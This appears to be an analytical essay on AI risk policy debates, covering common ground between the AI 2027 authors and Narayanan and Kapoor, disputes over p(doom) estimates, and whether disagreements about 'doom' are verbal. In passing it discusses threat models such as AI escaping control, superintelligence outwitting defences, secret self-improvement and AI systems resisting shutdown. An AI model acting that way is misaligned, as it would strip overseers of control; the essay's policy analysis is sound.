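One group, from the AI Futures Project, had written *AI 2027*. The other, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had written *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they set out the views they shared. In the table below, "strong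 AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper.

| Subject | Both groups | AI 2027 team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029, but nothing like a normal technology if it arrives within ten years | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and only through long feedback from real-world use |
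| Benchmarks | AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Some scores are good evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can do the job |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Probably fixed within ten years | Probably much longer |
| Alignment | Unsolved | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Helpful, but other controls can manage the effects |
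| AI improving itself | Dangerous if it happens fast and in secret | Likely to cause an explosion in capabilities | Likely to run into limits outside the laboratory |

Part of the benchmark forecast has already nearly come true. One of the tests it named was ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that test under standard conditions and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both groups thought such scores were possible, so the results do little to show which group is right.

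The policies they share are fairly specific. Both groups want:

- research on aligning AI, and on controlling systems that turn out to be misaligned;
- no current AI in autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions;
- companies to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers;
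- governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing and to notice a secret burst of progress;
- AI to spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible.

They also agree that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. This is close to the forecast A and B share, and it supports quite a lot of shared policy without anyone having to state a p(doom).

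AI researchers in general show some sign of the same pattern. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, about 70% thought that safety research deserved a higher priority than it had, although half put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or less. If similar people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them gave a low estimate and also wanted more safety research. But more research is among the least controversial proposals a survey could include.

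The joint list is similarly limited. It includes no cap on how capable a system a company may build, no pause and no treaty. The AI Futures Project later recommended a treaty that would delay superintelligence until 2040, while Narayanan and Kapoor had already advised governments to reject restrictions on AI development. The agreement also mostly covers the years before strong AGI. After that, the AI 2027 team expects every safeguard except alignment to stop working, so the two groups may want different policies when the stakes are highest.

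### Why splitting the difference is difficult

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the two groups could settle on a position halfway between their views. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written while the joint article was still in preparation, they argue that each view is a set of interdependent assumptions about how technology changes society, so someone who takes a few from each may end up with a contradictory position. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

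The two groups don't agree on where their views differ. The *AI 2027* team keeps asking the other group what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and considers it a weakness that they won't provide a scenario. They reply that such scenarios make sense only to someone who already accepts the *AI 2027* team's view. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, treats AI's ability to improve itself as a crux and was surprised that the other group's essay hardly mentioned it. They had left it out because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI are outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

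A policy based on the average of the two groups' probabilities might be unsuitable whichever group is right, because it would rely on keeping AI under control being moderately difficult. Doing so without solving alignment is not particularly hard if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but it will eventually be impossible if the AI 2027 team is right. The forum writer Froolow saw the same drawback in planning for a medium risk.

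Narayanan and Kapoor think agreement about policy matters more than agreement about beliefs. They argue that even the easy measures will be very hard to put into practice, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical ones.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

If policy doesn't need agreed beliefs, perhaps governments could make it without estimates of existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they say a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids a company to publish a model that anyone could download, it should explain the risk to the company, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't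 do that.

A forecaster might justify the figure with past cases or a reliable theory. Insurers have past cases for car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and the cases people compare it with, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, reveal very little about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers have a reliable theory for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out from them how often large ones occur, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop.

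That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, who have proven records on other questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

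A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

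This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between estimates of 1% and one in a million. It matters less for A and B, whose estimates are far from zero. If there were ten comparable events to test them on, the one closer to the truth would score better at least 94% of the time, but there are none.

The essay drew several replies. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed it in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and doesn't have to be based on past cases. That account of probability is correct, but the essay accepts that a person may assign a probability to a unique event. It objects to the state using that probability to justify coercing people, and a theory of personal belief can't settle whether the state may do so.

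Hickman (2024) responds to the argument more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it happened. Meanwhile, newspapers were publishing confident articles, some predicting an invasion and others predicting none. The changing forecast was useful even though there was no clean set of past cases for that event. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that wars are much less unusual than extinction by AI, and that Metaculus has a track record on such questions.

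Hickman also describes two people who put the risk from AI at one in a million and at 10%, and who consider how their estimates would change if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The optimist, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who gives it an 80% chance, would go only from 10% to 10.2%. The comparison shows where their expectations differ. The optimist's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, but nobody could have spotted this if she had just called the risk "negligible".

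The essay calls for policies that help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". This amounts to choosing as if the risk were zero, though it sounds neutral between A and B. Suppose a safeguard removes a tenth of the conditional risk, and its drawbacks outweigh its other benefits by 0.2% of the loss from a catastrophe. It is worth adopting at any conditional risk above 2.2%, so both A and B want it, but the essay's rule would exclude it. One reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the risk is high, and how anyone who thinks the risk so uncertain can be confident that restricting AI would make it worse.

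Narayanan and Kapoor justify the asymmetry by arguing that people who want to restrict others carry the burden of proof. This is reasonable when a restriction is severe, but applied to everything, it would also forbid minor precautions that almost everyone considers worthwhile, such as those a fire service takes.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about how officials use these figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. Experts achieve very little by putting numbers on vague fears if politicians turn those numbers back into vague feelings.

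### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier and that dangerous AI will get past it. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is hard to get, AI can be built with widely known methods. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones.

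Resilience puts defences in many places instead. Against hackers, it means paying people to find and report flaws, and using AI to test the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids before an attacker does. For years, security researchers have had freely available tools that find flaws far faster than any human. Defenders made good use of them, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Against engineered diseases, resilience means checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not a terrorist has had help from AI.

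They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Such measures also tend to grow. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking.

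Resilience is a sensible policy for both A and B, but not equally so. Suppose a set of defences would prevent 30% of the catastrophes that B fears, which begin with human attackers and leave time to respond, but only 2% of those that A fears, in which a superintelligence outwits human defences. The defences would then lower the total risk by 1.35 percentage points on B's view and by 1.08 on A's, so A would pay slightly less for them despite thinking the danger is twelve times as large. The AI 2027 team's doubts about control also suggest that resilience is worth less on A's view. An argument for resilience as the main policy therefore already assumes something about which of them is right.

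Governments haven't yet done much to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They noted in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and protection for researchers, which both camps support.

### Agreeing without agreeing why

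The joint list is an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. In a 1995 article of that name, he observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case, and on a modest principle that covers it, while disagreeing about what the law is for. They leave the deeper question out of the judgment. Similarly, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because ecosystems need the species, and a third because one of the species might contain a useful drug.

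The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about through agreement among people who had different reasons for supporting it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told of a meeting at which someone was amazed that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to the split in AI policy between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry about much more capable AI in the future. They recommended an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and some shared practical problem is urgent. The dispute between A and B plausibly meets both conditions. Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though the organizers offered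 money for persuading others.

Stix and Maas think that experts who quarrel in public lose influence. Their example is nanotechnology, where a bitter exchange in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. Both cases are hand-picked, and many other things affected their outcomes. A reader of the Asterisk article made a similar point about AI, thanking both groups for removing the excuse that experts can be ignored when they can't agree.

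Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement is a stopgap, can be too vague to guide anyone and may suddenly break down. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew because it wanted missile defences.

A rise in price is the simplest cause, because B will drop a safeguard that keeps getting more expensive long before A does, even if neither changes their mind about AI. Independent audits, for example, cost little when they only produce reports, but acting on one becomes expensive if it finds a fault in a product that is about to earn billions. The joint list does not specify whether the company must then cancel the launch.

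People who are all fairly worried about AI can still disagree sharply about a policy that could itself do great harm. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant found it very odd that someone's support might depend on whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. Another replied that a nuclear war wouldn't reduce the risk to zero and would have lasting consequences of its own. Suppose that the treaty would halve the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, but that enforcing it carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war half as bad as such a catastrophe. The war risk is then equivalent to 7.5 percentage points of existential risk. The treaty removes 5 points for someone who starts at 10% and 45 for someone who starts at 90%, so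 the first should oppose it and the second support it.

Leaving out the reasons for a policy also has a drawback, because officials who never hear why a measure is needed have little reason to keep it when it becomes inconvenient. One advocate in Europe has described a submission that about ten organizations made jointly to an international consultation. Most of them had earlier signed a call for red lines on AI. The submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading at the first danger they didn't believe in. The advocate's think tank refused to sign, though the drafters may have judged their audience correctly.

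### The debate over a ban

In November 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated whether to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which the joint list doesn't address. Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

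In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira asked both men for their p(doom). Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark thought humanity was more than 90% likely to lose control if companies could keep launching whatever they liked. Summing up afterwards, Shapira gave Ball's figure as 0.1% rather than 0.01%, and called the two men's policies "totally downstream" of their estimates. He thought they would start to propose very similar policies if their estimates met at 25% or 40%.

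Ball's figure requires mass death, while Tegmark's requires only a loss of control. Tegmark's also assumes that governments do nothing, and he said he was quite optimistic that they would act. Still, these differences in definition don't explain a gap that large, and it would be strange if the gap had no effect on the policies they want.

But Ball gave reasons that have little to do with a takeover. He said that a ban on superintelligence, however the law defined it, would also ban a system that only solved mathematics and sped up science. He expects people with other complaints to capture a licensing board and block a useful model because it might eliminate jobs. If the Supreme Court had to vote only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't worry about the results, but he still wouldn't support the law. His main fear is tyranny, in which a small group controls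 AI and most people have little power over their own lives. He thinks licensing makes that substantially more likely.

Suppose licensing halves the risk of a takeover but adds to the risk of a permanent tyranny, which is equally bad. If the risk of a takeover is 90%, licensing is worth having as long as it adds less than 45 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If the risk is 0.01%, the limit is 0.005 points. So at Tegmark's and Ball's estimates, Shapira is probably right that p(doom) determines whether to support licensing. At 25%, however, the limit is 12.5 points, and someone who expected licensing to add 15 would still oppose it. If Tegmark and Ball compromised on p(doom), they would support the same policy only if they also agreed about what regulators do with power.

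Tegmark and Ball came closer to agreeing on details than on the ban. Tegmark compared what he wanted to drug approval, in which a company has to convince independent experts that its product is safe enough. He said he would be very happy to start with one light rule requiring companies to make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he would have been open to a statement about which guarantees laboratories should give and how to test them, depending on the specifics.

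The call for a ban was itself an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people backed the same policy for different reasons. According to Tegmark, Mike Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed because he saw a loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. Tegmark defended the vague wording as a way to build political will first and leave the drafting to experts. The variety of motives alarmed Ball, who expected the same people to want their own concerns written into the law.

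People can also reach Ball's side of the argument without a low estimate of the risk. A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor writes in *AI is not normal technology* that their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason. On this view, AI is so powerful that the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### Who wanted to slow down in 2026

Less than a year later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI,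 agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

Mark Zuckerberg implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

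These positions aren't enough to infer each person's estimate of the risk, such as placing Amodei near A and Trump somewhere below B. Someone who shares A's 60% could oppose a slowdown because he expects a more reckless rival to take the lead, and someone who shares B's 5% could support one because he would give up little if every competitor had to join. Zuckerberg's remarks are consistent with a low estimate of the risk, but also with a high one combined with confidence in each company's own judgement. The leaders of these companies also have a commercial interest in how fast their competitors move.

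On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, nevertheless signed the same document. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026). Auditing was on the list that the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn up a year earlier. People who openly disagreed about slowing down could all accept auditing, at least when it was voluntary.

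### Asking for the policy instead

If people's policies can't be inferred from their risk estimates, one could ask for the policies directly. Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction is appealing for this reason, and "nothing" is an acceptable answer. One reader recalled a fruitless argument about the value of free speech. When he described the rules he would like social media sites to follow, he and his opponent quickly agreed. Tegmark and Ball had a similar experience when they moved from the word "ban" to what a company should have to demonstrate.

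Asking for the "minimum" policy causes problems, though. A reader imagined asking people in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. No policy could guarantee that, and he thought it would have been more useful to ask which policies best support peace, and how. He also saw no virtue in doing the least that prevents extinction. The question is easier for someone who believes that any superintelligence will escape control, because their answer is that nobody may build one. It therefore suits people with extreme views better than people like A, who thinks that several measures would each remove some of the risk.

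Another participant proposed asking which policy would make someone stop regarding extinction from AI as one of civilization's most urgent problems. This allows some risk to remain, but the answer now depends on how bad the other problems are. A third participant thought Yudkowsky's question might at least help build a coalition, though the coalition could be fragile. A and B could both answer "independent audits and a power to halt a launch", and not discover their disagreement until an auditor reported a one-in-ten chance of disaster and A wanted to halt the launch but B did not.

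## Is the remaining dispute empty in the philosophers' sense?

Because A and B sign the same proposals but still argue about 60% and 5%, an observer may conclude that their argument is empty. That could mean that they only use words differently, that no possible evidence could favour either of them, or that nobody's choices depend on who is right, even if they really disagree. Philosophers have criticised one another's disputes on all three grounds since the nineteenth century. A dispute may be empty in all three senses, but each can apply without the others.

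A verbal dispute exists only because the parties use a word differently. For example, a customer whose insurance policy covers accidents with "vehicles" falls off an electric scooter. She and the insurer agree about what happened and disagree only about what "vehicle" means. But a court can find evidence of how people use the word, and its ruling decides who pays the hospital.

A dispute that no evidence could settle may still be neither verbal nor idle. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), considers two people who agree on everything about a mouse except whether it is conscious. If they agree on all that anyone could observe about its brain and behaviour, no experiment can settle the question. Chalmers thinks they still have a real disagreement, though the philosopher Daniel Dennett would call the remaining question empty. If Chalmers is right, the answer could well affect how people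 should treat mice.

Chalmers gives an example of a merely idle dispute: whether the number of odd digits in the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. Nobody could write out that many digits, since they far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. But anyone with a computer can check the first thousand, which include 516 odd digits. A dispute about those thousand digits would be neither verbal nor beyond evidence, but it is hard to think of anyone whose plans depend on the answer.

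### The pragmatists' test

Charles Peirce argued in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that the purpose of thinking is to reach beliefs, and that a belief is a habit of acting in certain ways. Two beliefs therefore differ only if they would lead people to act differently in some possible situation. To get a clear idea of a thing, he recommended listing all its effects that might conceivably matter in practice, which he held were all the idea contained. His example was the wine at Mass, which Catholics believe literally becomes blood and most Protestants believe only represents it. Peirce called it foolish for them to think they disagree if they expect all the same effects on the senses, "here and hereafter".

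This test is easier to pass than it looks, because Peirce counts situations "no matter how improbable they may be". A, who puts the total risk at 54%, would press a button that prevented unsafe deployment forever but destroyed a tenth of the value of humanity's future, while B, who puts the risk at 4.5%, would not. That is enough to show that they have different beliefs by Peirce's standard, but since no such button exists, it doesn't show that their disagreement affects any real decision today.

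The main objection to Peirce is that a claim can be true or false without having any practical consequences. For example, the number of people in Rome when Julius Caesar died was either odd or even. Everyone understands what would make "odd" true, although nobody will ever find out and the answer makes no practical difference. Peirce anticipated the objection and considered forgotten facts of history and gems at the bottom of the sea. He replied that nobody can tell what science would discover if it went on for a million years, and that only a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. That is a good reason to be slow to call a question unanswerable, but it doesn't answer the objection if the evidence about Rome is gone for good.

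Peirce had more trouble with a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anything touches it. In 1878 he thought calling this diamond soft would be awkward but not false. By 1905 he had come to accept that it really would have resisted scratching. A question with no practical consequences can still have an answer, though it may not be worth asking.

William James introduced his version of pragmatism with a story in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). On a camping trip, he found his friends arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is clinging to a tree, and as the man walks round the tree to see it, it keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind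 it, because the squirrel always has its belly towards him. A few campers called this an evasion, but most were satisfied.

James drew from this the general rule that if nobody can trace any practical difference between two views, they mean practically the same thing and "all dispute is idle". The squirrel is an odd way to introduce the rule, because James resolved the campers' dispute by separating two meanings. If they had bet money on the answer, their dispute would have had a practical consequence but would still have been verbal.

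His other example shows the risk of declaring that a dispute has no consequences. Chemists had long argued about certain unstable substances. Some thought a hydrogen atom moved back and forth inside each molecule, and others thought each substance was a mixture of two compounds. James quotes the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought no experiment could tell these views apart and compared the chemists to people arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. In 1911 Ludwig Knorr cooled one of these substances far enough to separate it into two compounds.

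### Could any evidence favour one side?

Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, asked about evidence instead of practical effects. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928) he imagined two geographers who travel to Africa to look for a legendary mountain. One is a realist, who believes that the physical world exists independently of anyone's mind, and the other is an idealist, who denies it. They will agree about whether the mountain is there, how high it is and what shape it has, but as philosophers they will still disagree about whether it is "real" in some further sense. Carnap held that a statement has factual content only if someone can conceive of an experience that would support it or count against it. No experience could do that for the geographers' remaining dispute, so he called it a pseudoproblem. Chalmers recounts in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* that Carnap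 treated many of philosophy's central disputes as verbal, including the one about how the mind is related to the body. Chalmers shares Carnap's taste for dissolving disputes but thinks that more of them are real than Carnap did.

A familiar objection is that no experience could support or count against Carnap's own principle, so it has no factual content by its own standard. Carnap could reply that the principle is a recommendation about how to use language, and he did later treat the choice between ways of speaking as a practical matter, but other people could then reject the recommendation.

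Yudkowsky gives a popular version of the demand for evidence in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007). He advises people to ask what experiences a belief leads them to expect, and to give up the belief if it leads them to expect none. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One means vibrations in the air and the other means something that somebody hears. Both expect the same experiences, so they don't disagree about what happens in the forest.

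People can expect different experiences without having reason to act differently. Two passengers on a plane may disagree about whether it will land on time. They will soon find out who is right, but neither can do anything about it. The reverse can also happen. In a later essay, *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a spaceship that travels so far that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from it ever returning. People at home will see the same thing whether or not its passengers survive, but the passengers' survival matters a great deal to whether anyone should send them.

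A and B expect different things to follow an unsafe deployment. If an official gives each of them a 50% chance of being right and then sees humanity come through an unsafe deployment unharmed, the official should lower A's chance to 30%. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn that A had been right. But a claim can be true or false even if the people making the decision never see the outcome, as with the claim about the passengers in the spaceship example. A's and B's reasons also lead them to expect different things before any catastrophe, such as how often AI systems resist being turned off. So Carnap's complaint doesn't apply to them, whether or not useful evidence will arrive in time.

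### Banning the disputed word

The remaining possibility is that A and B mostly disagree about words. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, explains that if a dispute is verbal, the right response is to declare it over.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Looking the word up may not settle the dispute, because one camper could be wrong about what "round" means in English without being wrong about the squirrel. So Chalmers bans the word and asks the parties to state some part of their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't verbal too, the original dispute had some substance. If they can't, it was probably verbal. For example, people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he held the knife,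 but those arguing about whether Pluto is a planet usually have no other disagreement about Pluto. When each side has its own definition, Chalmers gives each definition a numbered name, such as "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", and asks whether the parties still disagree about either one.

Sometimes people can't restate a disagreement because they have run out of words. Two people might agree on every other fact about an act and still disagree about whether anyone ought to do it. If they can't use "ought", they will turn to "right" or "should", and without those words they can't state a disagreement that still seems real. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock and thinks they are rare. A critic can object that anyone losing an argument could declare a favourite word to be bedrock. Chalmers admits that the method isn't mechanical and depends on judgement about which disputes are clearly verbal. This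 hardly matters for a word like "doom", because plenty of plainer words describe the things it covers.

### What people mean by "doom"

In an online poll, 21 people interested in AI risk chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. About 80% didn't count a future in which AI takes control but people survive. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, groups extinction with permanent, severe disempowerment. A poll of 21 volunteers can't show how most people use the word "doom", but it shows that even fairly like-minded people use it differently.

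One respondent thought that if anyone builds AGI (AI about as capable as people), there is a 15% chance of mass death and a 60% chance that humans lose control without mass death. That person's p(doom) is therefore 15% or 75%, depending on whether "doom" includes loss of control. The gap is wider than the one between A's figure and B's, even though the respondent's beliefs about the future are the same under both definitions. The definition made little difference for another participant. He thought that people who are powerless, useless and in the way soon end up dead, so he saw no stable future in which humans live on under machine control.

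The phrase "existential threat" causes similar trouble. In 2023 Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, over whether AI research poses such a threat. LeCun suggested that it doesn't, because engineers will solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that someone would solve it. All three could have agreed that AI would be dangerous if nobody took precautions. But according to one commentator, LeCun thinks the solution is so obvious that nobody needs to make a special effort. Even without the phrase "existential threat", the three would still have had a real disagreement about the conditional risk, because they differed over whether engineers will take adequate precautions as a matter of course.

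### A and B without "doom" and "unsafe"

A and B have the same definition of existential catastrophe, but two people who met at a conference and exchanged the figures 60% and 5% might not. Suppose that A's 60% consists of a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 55% chance that people live on under permanent machine control. B could arrive at 5% in several ways:

| | Everyone dies | Machines keep control | Neither | Calls "doom" | Reports |
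|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 55% | 40% | both | 60% |
| B, version 1 | 5% | 55% | 40% | death only | 5% |
| B, version 2 | 5% | 15% | 80% | death only | 5% |
| B, version 3 | 2% | 3% | 95% | both | 5% |

In version 1, A and B agree about the chance of every outcome, and the whole 55-point gap comes from their different definitions. In version 2, B would report 20% under A's definition, so 15 points of the gap are verbal and 40 are real. In version 3, the definitions make no difference and the whole gap is real. Someone who hears only "60%" and "5%" can't tell which version applies.

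Even the first pair's dispute may not be merely verbal, because they may have chosen different definitions of "doom" because they care about different things. Suppose A thinks that life under machine control would be 90% as bad as extinction, and B thinks it would be 10% as bad. If each outcome is weighted by how bad they think it is, A's conditional risk is equivalent to a 54.5% chance of extinction and B's to a 10.5% chance. The safeguard priced at 2% of the loss is worth buying only if that chance is above 22%, so A would buy it and B wouldn't, although they agree on every probability. Banning the word "doom" shows that they disagree about values, although their two figures for "doom" made it look like a disagreement about facts. If they can't explain this disagreement in more basic terms, it may be one of Chalmers's bedrock disputes.

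Participants in the poll disagreed about values at least as widely. The respondent who gave 15% and 60% thought that developing AGI would become unacceptable only at a p(doom) of 80%, partly because AI rulers would probably help to end poverty and ageing. A high p(doom) is easier to tolerate when the definition of doom is wide enough to include some fairly pleasant futures. Another participant thought that accepting a chance of extinction amounts to being willing to kill that share of humanity on average, and that a million deaths and a billion were both monstrous. Neither participant needs to know whether A or B is right to decide whether developing AGI is acceptable, because the first would accept a risk of either 5% or 60% and the second would reject both.

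If A and B stop using the word "unsafe", their initial agreement may disappear. Chalmers points out that agreement can be verbal too, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. People can differ about how strong the case for trusting a system must be before anyone deploys it. Suppose A calls a launch "unsafe" only if it is reckless, meaning that a company ignores clear warnings. B uses the word for any launch without a rigorous safety case, which includes many fairly careful ones. Both put the probability of "unsafe deployment" at 90%, but B's figure consists of a 30% chance of a reckless launch and a 60% chance of a careful but unproven one. If B puts the risk of catastrophe at 13% for the reckless kind and 1% for the careful kind, the weighted average is B's 5% risk from unsafe deployment.

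By A's definition, then, B puts unsafe deployment at 30% and the conditional risk at 13%. B's total risk is still 4.5%, but much of the disagreement is now about how likely unsafe deployment is. The two conditional risks differ by a factor of less than five instead of twelve. A and B should check that they share a forecast before asking whether their remaining dispute matters.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

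People often keep arguing about a word when they know they define it differently, and they aren't always wasting their time. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each is pressing the other to use it in a certain way. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how best to use a word, in which people mostly use the word itself instead of openly discussing its meaning. They think such negotiations are very common. They use a thought experiment by R. M. Hare, in which a missionary meets cannibals who call people "good" for collecting scalps, and replies that killing is not good. Hare thought the missionary and the cannibals must mean the same thing by "good" because they clearly disagree, but Plunkett and Sundell deny that this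 follows.

A safety policy gives people good reason to negotiate over what "safe" means. Suppose a law forbids companies to deploy unsafe systems, and an auditor puts the chance of catastrophe from a new model at one in a thousand. The regulator and the company both accept this figure, but the regulator calls the model unsafe and the company calls it safe. Since they agree about the model, someone using James's method could distinguish two senses of "safe" and tell them they are both right. But that would not settle whether the law allows the company to deploy the model.

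Similarly, Anthropic's revised safety policy makes a pause depend on having a "significant" lead. Two employees who agree that the lead is three months could still argue about whether that is significant, and the answer might decide whether the company pauses.

Chalmers does not object to such arguments. He grants that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" makes a serious difference to people's lives, and that calling something "torture" affects how people feel about it. He also thinks people can sensibly ask what a word ought to mean. His method is still useful here because, without the word "unsafe", the regulator and the company have to discuss what they actually disagree about, which is how large a risk anyone may impose on everybody else. Lawmakers should have that discussion before they write the law, because a judge who later applies it cannot set the word aside.

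The meaning of "doom" is open to the same kind of negotiation. Counting disempowerment as doom raises the reported figure, which listeners tend to take as the chance that everyone dies. Leaving it out gives a lower, more reassuring figure that excludes futures in which humans have permanently lost control. Both definitions can be abused, and publishing both figures would remove most of the temptation.

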